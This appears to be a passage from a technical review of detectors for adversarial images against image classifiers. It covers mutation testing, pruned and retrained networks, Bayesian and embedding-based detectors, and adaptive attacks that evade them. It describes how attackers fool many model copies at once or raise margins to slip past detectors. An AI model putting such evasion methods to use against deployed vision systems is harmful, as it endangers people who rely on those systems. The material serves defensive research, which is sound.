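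The reversed test can also produce false alarms that have nothing to do with depth, because heavily altered networks tend to favour certain classes. *PSBD* reports that, even in a network without a backdoor, about 60% of the normal training images that changed class under dropout moved to the same class. A normal image in a favoured class will probably keep its label and look suspiciously stable. Hou and colleagues saw a similar problem with WaNet, where their detector wrongly flagged 69% of normal images from the backdoor's target class but only 8% from other classes.

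A detector that alters images instead of networks has had some success flagging inputs that are either too fragile or too stable. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) measured how much random noise changed the network's output for an image and how many steps a further attack needed to change its label. Natural images were stable under noise but close to a decision boundary in some directions. When an attacker made adversarial images equally stable under noise, those images ended up further from the boundary than natural ones, so the second measurement exposed them.

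An attacker can try to satisfy both conditions at once. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that evading a similar detector requires an adversarial image that is at least as robust to noise as an average normal image, but no more confident. Yu and colleagues caught 49% of adversarial images at a false alarm rate of 20% when the attacker knew about both of their measurements. The equivalent for model mutation testing would be an adversarial example whose LCR matches that of normal images under both light and heavy mutation. Adding the reversed test would make such an example harder for an attacker to find, but neither test would flag it.

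## Using more diverse models to catch what mutants miss

Heavier mutation makes more adversarial inputs change label, but also more normal ones. This tradeoff affects any detector that compares a network with altered versions of itself. If the versions are only slightly altered, they share most of the original's mistakes, including those an attacker has engineered. Altering them more introduces many new mistakes, each of which can cause a false alarm.

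More disagreement therefore doesn't always improve detection. The diversity that matters for detection is how often the models disagree on adversarial inputs, given a fixed rate of disagreement on normal ones. Suppose two sets of models each relabel 5% of normal inputs. If the first set relabels 30% of adversarial inputs and the second relabels 80%, the second is more diverse.

The original network labels every normal input correctly, so another model disagrees with it only when that model makes a mistake. More accurate models therefore disagree less often on normal inputs. On an adversarial input the original network is wrong, so another model disagrees unless it makes the same mistake. Disagreement on these inputs is high when attacks don't transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network seldom fools another.

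*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) reports how often Carlini-Wagner examples made for one network with $\kappa = 0$ transfer to a second network with the same architecture but separate training. The second network mislabelled 6.7% of them on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on German traffic signs. The table compares these rates with those for Wang and colleagues' mutants, made with Neuron Activation Inverse at the highest mutation rate. The limits for normal images assume that both networks are equally accurate.

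| Dataset | Models | Disagreement on normal images | Disagreement on Carlini-Wagner images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mutants | 3.9% | 27.7% |
| MNIST | Separately trained | At most 0.6% | At least 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mutants | 7.3% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separately trained | At most 26% | At least 83% |

The comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and attack settings, but on MNIST the separately trained network detected more adversarial inputs and raised fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-10, where Song and colleagues' network was only 79.6% accurate, the extra detection could come with many more false alarms.

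Separate training doesn't fully solve the problem of adversarial examples deep inside the wrong class. When Song and colleagues raised $\kappa$, which pushes images further past the decision boundary, the CIFAR-10 attacks fooled the second network more often but also had to change the images more. On MNIST, the distortion was obvious at $\kappa = 45$, and at 95 it sometimes erased the digit.

### How Graph-Guided Testing builds its models

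Graph-Guided Testing (GGT), which Chen and colleagues published in *Computers & Security* in 2024, builds and uses its pruned networks in four steps.

The first step is to draw a random graph with 64 nodes, each linked to three others. This uses 96 of the 2,016 possible links. A program then adjusts the average path length, which is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. It repeatedly swaps the endpoints of two links, which leaves every node with three links. It keeps a swap if the graph stays connected and the average path length moves towards a chosen range.

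The second step uses the graph to decide which weights to keep. Each layer of a convolutional network takes in a stack of channels, which are filtered versions of the image, and produces a new stack. GGT divides the channels in each layer among the graph's 64 nodes. It keeps the weights between an input channel and an output channel only if the graph links their nodes, and sets the rest to zero.

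Suppose a layer has 128 input channels and 128 output channels, so that each node gets two of each. The layer has 16,384 connections between channels. Each of the 64 nodes has three neighbours, and each link from a node to a neighbour covers four connections, so 768 connections remain. In general, if each of $N$ nodes has $k$ links, the share removed is

$$1 - \frac{k}{N} = 1 - \frac{3}{64} \approx 95.3\%$$

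The third step is to retrain the network with the remaining weights. Chen and colleagues found that this restored most of the accuracy. The original networks were 93.03% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 95.63% on SVHN, and every pruned network reached at least 85.34% and 91.35%, respectively. A pruned network with the minimum accuracy would label 8% to 16% of normal CIFAR-10 images and 4% to 9% of normal SVHN images differently from the original, depending on how many mistakes the two networks share.

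Finally, the detector calculates the label change rate (LCR) over the pruned networks and applies the same sequential test as model mutation testing, using at most 100 networks per input.

### What GGT detected

GGT caught 93.61% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10, using 30 networks on average, and 94.46% on SVHN, using 28.5. On adversarial inputs with a confidence above 0.9, it caught 94.30% on CIFAR-10 and 91.70% on SVHN, whereas the detection rate of model mutation testing fell by 12 to 16 percentage points.

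With a stricter limit of 20 networks, GGT still caught about 61% of the confident examples on each dataset. The test requires at least 15 label changes to flag an example, so at least 15 of the first 20 pruned networks must have given those examples a different label from the original network's wrong one.

Chen and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate, so these detection rates alone can't show that GGT's models are more diverse. AUROC is more informative because it also accounts for normal inputs. The table shows GGT's AUROC with the shortest average path lengths, and how much it differs from the AUROC of mutants made with Neuron Activation Inverse.

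| Inputs | CIFAR-10, GGT | Difference | SVHN, GGT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | 0.994 | −0.004 | 0.989 | +0.039 |
| JSMA | 0.993 | +0.014 | 0.993 | +0.031 |
| DeepFool | 0.992 | +0.019 | 0.997 | +0.032 |
| FGSM | 0.984 | +0.062 | 0.979 | +0.103 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.973 | +0.056 | 0.995 | +0.102 |
| Local search | 0.964 | +0.024 | 0.984 | +0.051 |
| Wrongly labelled | 0.939 | +0.015 | 0.908 | +0.018 |

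The largest gains were on FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images, which were the hardest to separate from normal ones using mutants. If the ROC curves have the usual symmetrical shape, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 86% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 instead of 62%, and 97% on SVHN instead of 54%. By this estimate, GGT's networks are more diverse than mutants.

The gains were small for wrongly labelled images, probably because networks trained on the same pictures tend to get the same ones wrong. This could be an advantage for detecting attacks. On SVHN, mutants separated Carlini-Wagner images and wrongly labelled images from normal ones about equally well, while GGT did much better on the Carlini-Wagner images. A high LCR from pruned networks may therefore be a more specific sign of an attack than one from mutants.

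GGT also needs much less computation for each input. A pruned network takes about 5% of the arithmetic of the original, so running 30 of them takes about as much computation as 1.6 runs of the original. Mutants are full-sized, and Chen and colleagues' comparison used an average of 51 on CIFAR-10 and 77 on SVHN. Like model mutation testing, GGT probably needs more networks for normal inputs than for adversarial ones. With a threshold below about 13%, even 100 agreements in a row are too few to accept an input as normal. Running all 100 networks would still take only about as much computation as 5 runs of the original.

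These figures count arithmetic operations, but actual running times depend on how well the hardware handles sparse networks. GGT also takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to train up to 100 networks for each classifier. The memoization that Ghanbari and colleagues use for mutants wouldn't help if retraining has changed the early layers.

### Retraining or graphs

Chen and colleagues expected sparse graphs to make the models diverse, but their experiments don't separate the effect of the graphs from that of retraining. They did vary the average path length, using six ranges from 3–5 to 13–15 links, with 100 graphs in each. Shorter paths gave slightly more accurate networks, but the AUROC for each group of inputs varied by less than 0.01 across the six ranges. On SVHN, some of the longer paths did slightly better than the shortest.

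Path length therefore seems to matter very little. The effect of pruning is less clear, because all six sets of networks had 95% of their weights removed. Measuring it would require comparing GGT with full-sized networks trained from different starting points, and with networks pruned by the same amount without using a graph. The sets would also need to disagree on normal images to the same degree.

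Song and colleagues' transfer results suggest that separately trained, full-sized networks would disagree with the original on most Carlini-Wagner images. Pruning alone may add less disagreement, since adversarial examples often fool pruned versions of the network they were made for. Most likely, retraining accounts for much of GGT's diversity, while pruning makes it practical to run 30 networks on every input.

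### Other ways to make models disagree

Several other detectors also vary the network. *Adversarial Sample Detection via Channel Pruning* describes one that removes whole channels instead of individual connections. Song and colleagues retrain noisy copies of the original network, which they call fork models. Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, train a single network with random weights. Wang, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Freeze-and-mutate*, use mutants but leave part of the network unchanged.

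| Method | What varies | Retraining | Cost per input | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel pruning | Which channels remain | Usually, to restore accuracy | Runs of very small networks | Pruned networks tended to relabel adversarial inputs |
| Fork models | All weights, through noise and further training | Yes, for every model | One full run per model, less with early stopping | Attacks fooled a separately trained network 7% to 17% of the time |
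| Bayesian network | All weights, drawn again for each run | One training run with twice the parameters | Several runs of one network | AUROC of 0.94 to 0.999 |
| Freeze-and-mutate | Weights outside a fixed core | Apparently none | A small number of mutants | AUROC usually similar to or better than that of earlier mutants |

To make a fork model, Song and colleagues add random noise to every weight. The noise is drawn uniformly between $w$ times the smallest weight in that part of the network and $w$ times the largest. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.4 and $w$ is 0.1, each weight changes by an amount between −0.05 and 0.04. Training then continues until accuracy on a separate set of images has not improved for five rounds.

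Retraining a noisy copy is faster than training from scratch. With $w = 0.1$, it took 11 or 12 passes through the training data, compared with 22 to 44 from scratch. Making 20 fork models for traffic signs took about 45 minutes on a small computer suited to vehicles. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that a fork model could end up close to the original again. Their transfer results came from networks trained from scratch, so they may overstate how much fork models disagree with the original.

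The fork models vote without the original network. The system accepts the input if enough of them agree and flags it otherwise. In either case, it can return the most common label, so the defence may recover the correct label as well as detect the attack. Running the models one at a time and stopping once the evidence was strong enough cut the running time by a factor of up to five.

However, leaving out the original network's label discards useful evidence. Song and colleagues trained 20 new networks for each dataset and tested them on 570 Carlini-Wagner examples. All 20 gave the same label on 49% of the examples, so checking only whether they agreed would miss nearly half of the attacks. In 99.5% of those cases, the shared label was correct, so every new network disagreed with the original and the LCR would be 100%. All 20 gave the same wrong label on only about one example in 400.

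### Random weights and protected cores

A Bayesian neural network has a bell curve for each weight instead of a fixed value. Training sets the centre and width of each curve, and every run draws new weights from these curves. This resembles Gaussian Fuzzing, except that training determines how much each weight can vary without making the network inaccurate.

Li and colleagues' detector, BATER, runs an input several times and records the values inside selected layers instead of counting label changes. It then measures how far the distribution of these values is from the one that training images of the predicted class produce, and a small classifier uses these distances to decide whether the input is adversarial. The attacks in the main experiments averaged over several draws of the weights, which favours adversarial examples that fool most draws. The labels of these examples might therefore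 rarely change between runs, but the values inside the network could still look unusual.

BATER's random weights seem to improve detection. On PGD images from CIFAR-10, BATER had an AUROC of at least 0.915 for every class. The same procedure with fixed weights scored between 0.41 and 0.73, though it could use only one run per input because repeated runs would give the same values. On MNIST, where fixed weights already scored 0.87 or more, random weights helped much less.

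BATER also did well on deep adversarial examples. When Li and colleagues set the Carlini-Wagner attack's $\kappa$ to 10 and 20, BATER's AUROC was at least 0.98 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. But unlike GGT, which needs no adversarial examples, BATER learned from them, and the best layers depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD had more effect in later layers and Carlini-Wagner in earlier ones. For the high-confidence examples, the procedure selected different layers again. The results therefore don't show how well BATER would detect a deep attack that it had not trained on.

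Wang, Chen and Xu's detector, NetChopper, addresses the dilemma more directly. It finds the core of the network, the part most closely associated with what the network learned in training, and mutates only the rest. If the core is enough to keep normal inputs' labels stable, the other weights can change more without causing false alarms. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, NetChopper needed only a few mutants, and its AUROC was generally higher than or similar to mMutant's.

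How well this works on confident adversarial examples probably depends on which weights produce the wrong label. Mutating the weights outside the core could expose an attack that exploits them, but if the attack works through the core, every mutant would make the same mistake.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Two recent detectors look for disagreement or instability without making altered copies of the network. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) uses a single encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each class has a prototype, usually the average embedding of its training images. KoALA finds the prototype closest to the input's embedding under each of two distance measures, and flags the input if the two prototypes belong to different classes.

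One measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is sensitive to small changes spread across many of the numbers. The other, which Li and Shoukry call $L_0$, counts how many numbers differ from the prototype by more than 0.75 times the average difference, and is more sensitive to large changes in a few places. The idea is that an attack with a limited budget can't satisfy both measures at once. Before using the detector, someone has to fine-tune the encoder on clean images so that the two measures normally agree.

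Li and Shoukry prove that an attack must cause disagreement if the prototypes are far enough apart and the change to the embedding is small enough. On a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, about two-thirds of the test images met the conditions when each colour value could change by up to 2/255, and KoALA made no errors on them. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, only about 10% met the conditions. The conditions depend on the true class, so a detector can't check at run time whether the guarantee applies.

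The overall results are less consistent. An extended version of KoALA caught 97% of PGD images on ResNet-18 at a limit of 2/255. But in a comparison with other detectors, it caught only 71% at the same limit. The comparison left out images that KoALA had already flagged before the attack, but there were too few of these to explain the gap. On CLIP, the highest detection rate was 94%, but about 30% of the alarms were false. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, this means KoALA flagged roughly 40% of the clean ones.

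KoALA might also miss deep adversarial examples. Both measures use the same embedding, so if an attack moves the embedding close to the wrong prototype, they may agree on the wrong class. The proof assumes the embedding doesn't change that much, and the experiments allowed input changes of at most 4/255.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs together instead of judging each one separately. The detector compares how widely the embeddings spread out in the batch and in a set of clean images. It also compares how each image's embedding varies when random noise is added to the image. This second comparison is closer to nMutant than to model mutation testing. The detector repeatedly shuffles the two sets together (a permutation test) to set a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

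On batches of ten PGD images from CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 4/255, USAD detected every batch, while the best competing test detected 75%. Using only the spread of the embeddings also detected every batch. Using only sensitivity to noise, which reflects instability around each image, detected 49%.

USAD is better suited to bursts of attacks than to isolated attacks. When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, it detected 35% of the batches. If one input in a thousand were an attack, about 95% of batches of that size would contain no attacks, and most of the rest would contain one. An alarm also doesn't identify which images in the batch are adversarial, and a harmless change in the kind of images arriving could trigger it.

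Both detectors have been tried on transformers, the architecture behind most current large models. Li and Shoukry used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and attacked it with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Zhou and colleagues used ViT-B-16 and two ResNets, with the same three attacks plus FGSM and BIM. Li and Shoukry compared their detector with two older ones, feature squeezing and MagNet, while Zhou and colleagues mainly compared theirs with other batch tests. Neither comparison included mutants or GGT, so we can learn little from these results about how well mutation-based detection works on transformers.

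GGT couldn't be applied to them directly, because Chen and colleagues' way of turning a graph into a mask works only for convolutional networks. Fork models don't have that restriction, but retraining 20 copies of a large model would take a lot of compute. Mutants need no retraining, so they could be easier to try on large models, though they are less diverse.

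## Attackers who know about the detector

Ready-made attacks are not designed to evade the detector, so any sign it picks up is a side effect. A high detection rate against these attacks shows that attackers leave the sign when they don't know about it. Only an adaptive attack, designed with the detector in mind, can show whether they could avoid leaving it.

Wang and colleagues didn't report testing their method against an adaptive attack, although they motivate it by pointing out that a systematic evaluation had found most earlier defences ineffective. They also don't mention adaptive attacks among the limitations of their experiments. In 2021, *Attack as Defense* said it was unclear whether model mutation testing would survive adaptive attacks, but didn't try any, on the grounds that such attacks are usually designed for one specific defence. Chen and colleagues compared the method with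 GGT but didn't test either against an adaptive attack. The most useful evidence therefore comes from related detectors.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers with no, limited or full knowledge of the detector.

Even against attackers who didn't know about them, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. One of the six, which uses the classifier's internal activity, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

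None of the ten detectors withstood a fully informed attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner measured protection by how much more an attacker had to change an image to fool both the classifier and the detector than to fool the classifier alone. The table shows the average $L_2$ change for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Classifier alone | With detector |
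|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading internal activity | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Closeness to training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

Some detectors relied on signs of an attack that were quirks of one dataset. One detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted combination of patterns. Adversarial MNIST images had unusually large weights on the patterns that vary least across the dataset. These patterns are concentrated in the border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits but not in attacked ones. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

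On CIFAR-10, the detector that measures closeness to training images rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical of their class than the originals. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had believed were intrinsic to them. The same objection applies to the LCR, because it depends partly on how far past the decision boundary an attack stops, and the attacker can choose that distance.

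### The dropout detector

Of the ten detectors, the dropout half of Feinman and colleagues' detector is the most similar to model mutation testing. Unlike the LCR, its score uses the output probabilities, so it can react to changes too small to change the label.

When attackers didn't know about the detector, it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, because its score was hard to optimise against directly. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that many random versions of the network would all give the same wrong label, and 98% of these attempts succeeded.

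Evading the detector required larger changes. On CIFAR-10 they were about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see them. Their average size of 1.1 is well below the largest possible under the common limit of 8/255 per colour value. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work.

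Their failed first attempt is a warning about adaptive tests in general. If they had stopped there, the detector would have seemed fairly robust.

### Whether many models are harder to fool than one

Chen and colleagues argue that detectors based on a single model are easy to target, because an attacker can add the detector's criterion to the goals of the attack. They expect methods that use many models, such as model mutation testing and GGT, to resist such attacks better. They also describe all ten of the 2017 detectors as single-model methods, which isn't quite right for the dropout detector. It has one set of trained weights but uses many random versions of the network. It was harder to fool than most of the others, which supports part of their argument, but its results also show that an attacker can fool many random versions at once.

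The second test is of BATER, the detector with random weights by Li and colleagues. To attack it, they designed a version of PGD that is also meant to suppress the differences BATER looks for. The table compares this attack with standard PGD.

| Dataset | AUROC, standard | AUROC, tailored | Caught at 1% false alarms, standard | Caught at 1% false alarms, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.989 | 0.945 | 73.3% | 51.9% |
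| CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.893 | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.976 | 0.915 | 72.9% | 22.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was still fairly high at 0.893, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it did worse than flagging images at random. Part of the drop may be because Li and colleagues let BATER use only its last few layers in the tailored test. But the test may also understate the detector's weakness, since its designers may not have attacked it as hard as others would.

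Mutants may be easier to fool together than these random networks, because each is a copy of the same network with only a few weights changed. In the first-order estimate, each mutant's margin is the original margin plus a random shift. An attacker who increases the original margin, without making the scores more sensitive to the weights, therefore makes the label more stable on every mutant, and doesn't need to know which mutants the detector uses. The 90% accuracy filter also helps the attacker by removing the mutants that differ most from the original.

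Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *MUTEN*, provide some indirect evidence of how similarly mutants respond. They used mutants alongside the original network to improve standard attacks on networks whose gradients give attackers little useful information. Their mutation operators included all four that Wang and colleagues used. For FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, one mutant gave 61% to 74% of the improvement that ten gave, and the benefit mostly levelled off at about five. One would expect this if later mutants largely repeat the information in earlier ones.

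The Carlini-Wagner attack was an exception. Using one mutant made it slightly less successful, and it improved only with more. Guo and colleagues also found that sets of mutants chosen for their diversity worked better than random sets, and random sets worked better than sets of similar mutants. They measured attacks on the original network, without a detector, so their results don't show how often an input that is stable on some mutants is stable on the rest.

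### Keeping the models secret and renewing them

One way to defend a detector that uses many models is to hide them from the attacker, as Song and colleagues do in their moving target defence. They assume the attacker has the original network, the training data and a full description of the method, but not the random numbers each device uses to make its own models. Each device has different models and can replace the oldest ones when idle, for example while an electric car charges overnight. An attack that works on one car may then fail on another, or on the same car a month later.

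Song and colleagues call the models "quasi-secret" because an attacker who knows the starting point and the method knows a lot about the resulting models. They aim to make attacks harder rather than impossible. They also assume that stealing a device's models would require physical access, which an attacker could use to do more direct damage.

In Song and colleagues' tests with 20 models for traffic signs and a person checking every alarm, nearly all attacks failed at a false alarm rate of 4%, so the person had to check one clean sign in 25. However, every attack targeted the original network. Under their own assumptions, an attacker could also train a set of similar models and look for an input that fools all of them. Song and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier defence, which chose at random from three to six models that the attacker knew, but they didn't test such an attack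 on their own defence.

An attack on the dropout detector suggests that the concern is serious. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the protected network on different parts of the MNIST training data and attacked one of them. About 90% of the resulting images also fooled the other copy. Increasing the average change to the images by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%, so keeping the network secret made the attack harder but didn't stop it.

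Keeping the mutants secret would probably offer less protection than keeping separately trained networks secret. An input's label change rate (LCR) doesn't depend on which mutants the defender has stored, so an attacker who has the original weights, the mutation operator and the mutation rate could estimate it by generating other mutants. An input with an LCR exactly at the MNIST threshold of 4.41% would keep its label on all of 100 random mutants only about 1% of the time, so even a modest sample is informative. The defender can quickly replace the mutants, but the new ones come from the same distribution and give roughly the same LCR.

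Secrecy helps more if the attacker lacks the original weights, or if the hidden models differ enough that inputs that fool one set rarely fool another. Song and colleagues' results on MNIST suggest that fork models, which are retrained from a noisy copy of the original network, don't always differ enough. Using networks trained from scratch gave the correct label for nearly 100% of adversarial images, but using fork models did so less often, because more of the attacks on the original network also fooled them.

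### Forcing attackers to make visible changes

A detector can also be useful if evading it requires changes that people would notice. The 2017 results offer some support for this on MNIST, where evading the two strongest detectors nearly doubled the average change and brought it close to what people can see. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained invisible for every detector.

This defence depends on a person or a second detector checking the images. *Attack as Defense* tried a second detector on MNIST. Its main detector, which attacks each image again, works best on small changes. The second was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal images and tends to reproduce heavily altered ones badly. The attacker used the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa$, the required margin, set between 0 and 20.

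Together, the two detectors caught every adversarial image, because each caught the ones the other missed. On its own, the main detector caught every image up to $\kappa = 15$ and missed about 3% at $\kappa = 20$. The autoencoder missed about 21% at $\kappa = 0$ and none at $\kappa = 20$.

The test may have stopped just before the main detector would have started to fail. In a smaller experiment, the number of steps needed to re-attack an image rose from 1 at $\kappa = 0$ to 43 at $\kappa = 8$, or by about 5 for each unit. If that trend continued, the number would reach about 105 at $\kappa = 20$, near the threshold of 122 that one version of the detector used on a different MNIST network. The attacker could also have changed the images more, since the experiment allowed an $L_2$ change of up to 8.4, more than three times the average at $\kappa = 8$. If the main detector failed, the combination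 would depend on the autoencoder, which the attack didn't try to evade.

### Combining detection with adversarial training

Adversarial training also forces attackers to make larger changes, so it could work well with a detector that catches small ones. *Attack as Defense* tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, limiting the attacker to an $L_2$ change of 1.6. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

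| $\kappa$ | Adversarial training alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 0% |
| 10 | 21% | At most 3% |
| 15 or more | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline result, the fall from 72% to 0%, is for $\kappa = 0$, where the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. The result at $\kappa = 10$ better measures what the detector adds against an adaptive attack. At $\kappa = 15$ and above, the detector makes no difference because the attack can't reach such a large margin within the permitted change.

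These low success rates therefore depend on the limit of 1.6. In one example without such a tight limit, an attacker who had to beat both defences could still get an aeroplane classified as a cat, but the silhouette of a cat became visible in the picture. This is reassuring if a person will see the image, but much less so if a machine acts on it unsupervised. The detector also raises false alarms, since its threshold in the main experiments was set to flag 10% of normal inputs.

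Another assumption is that raising $\kappa$ is the best attack available. *Attack as Defense* considered a more direct attack, which would try to raise the detector's step count, but rejected it as infeasible without running it. The step count doesn't change smoothly with the image, so an attack can't follow its gradient, and running one attack inside another would take too much computation. But Carlini and Wagner also found the dropout detector's score hard to optimise against, and they succeeded by optimising for an easier goal instead.

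The results may not carry over to model mutation testing either. *Attack as Defense* notes that many defences make an adversarially trained network less robust than it would be on its own. To find out whether mutation testing does the same, someone would have to test mutants of an adversarially trained network against an attacker who was trying to keep the LCR low.
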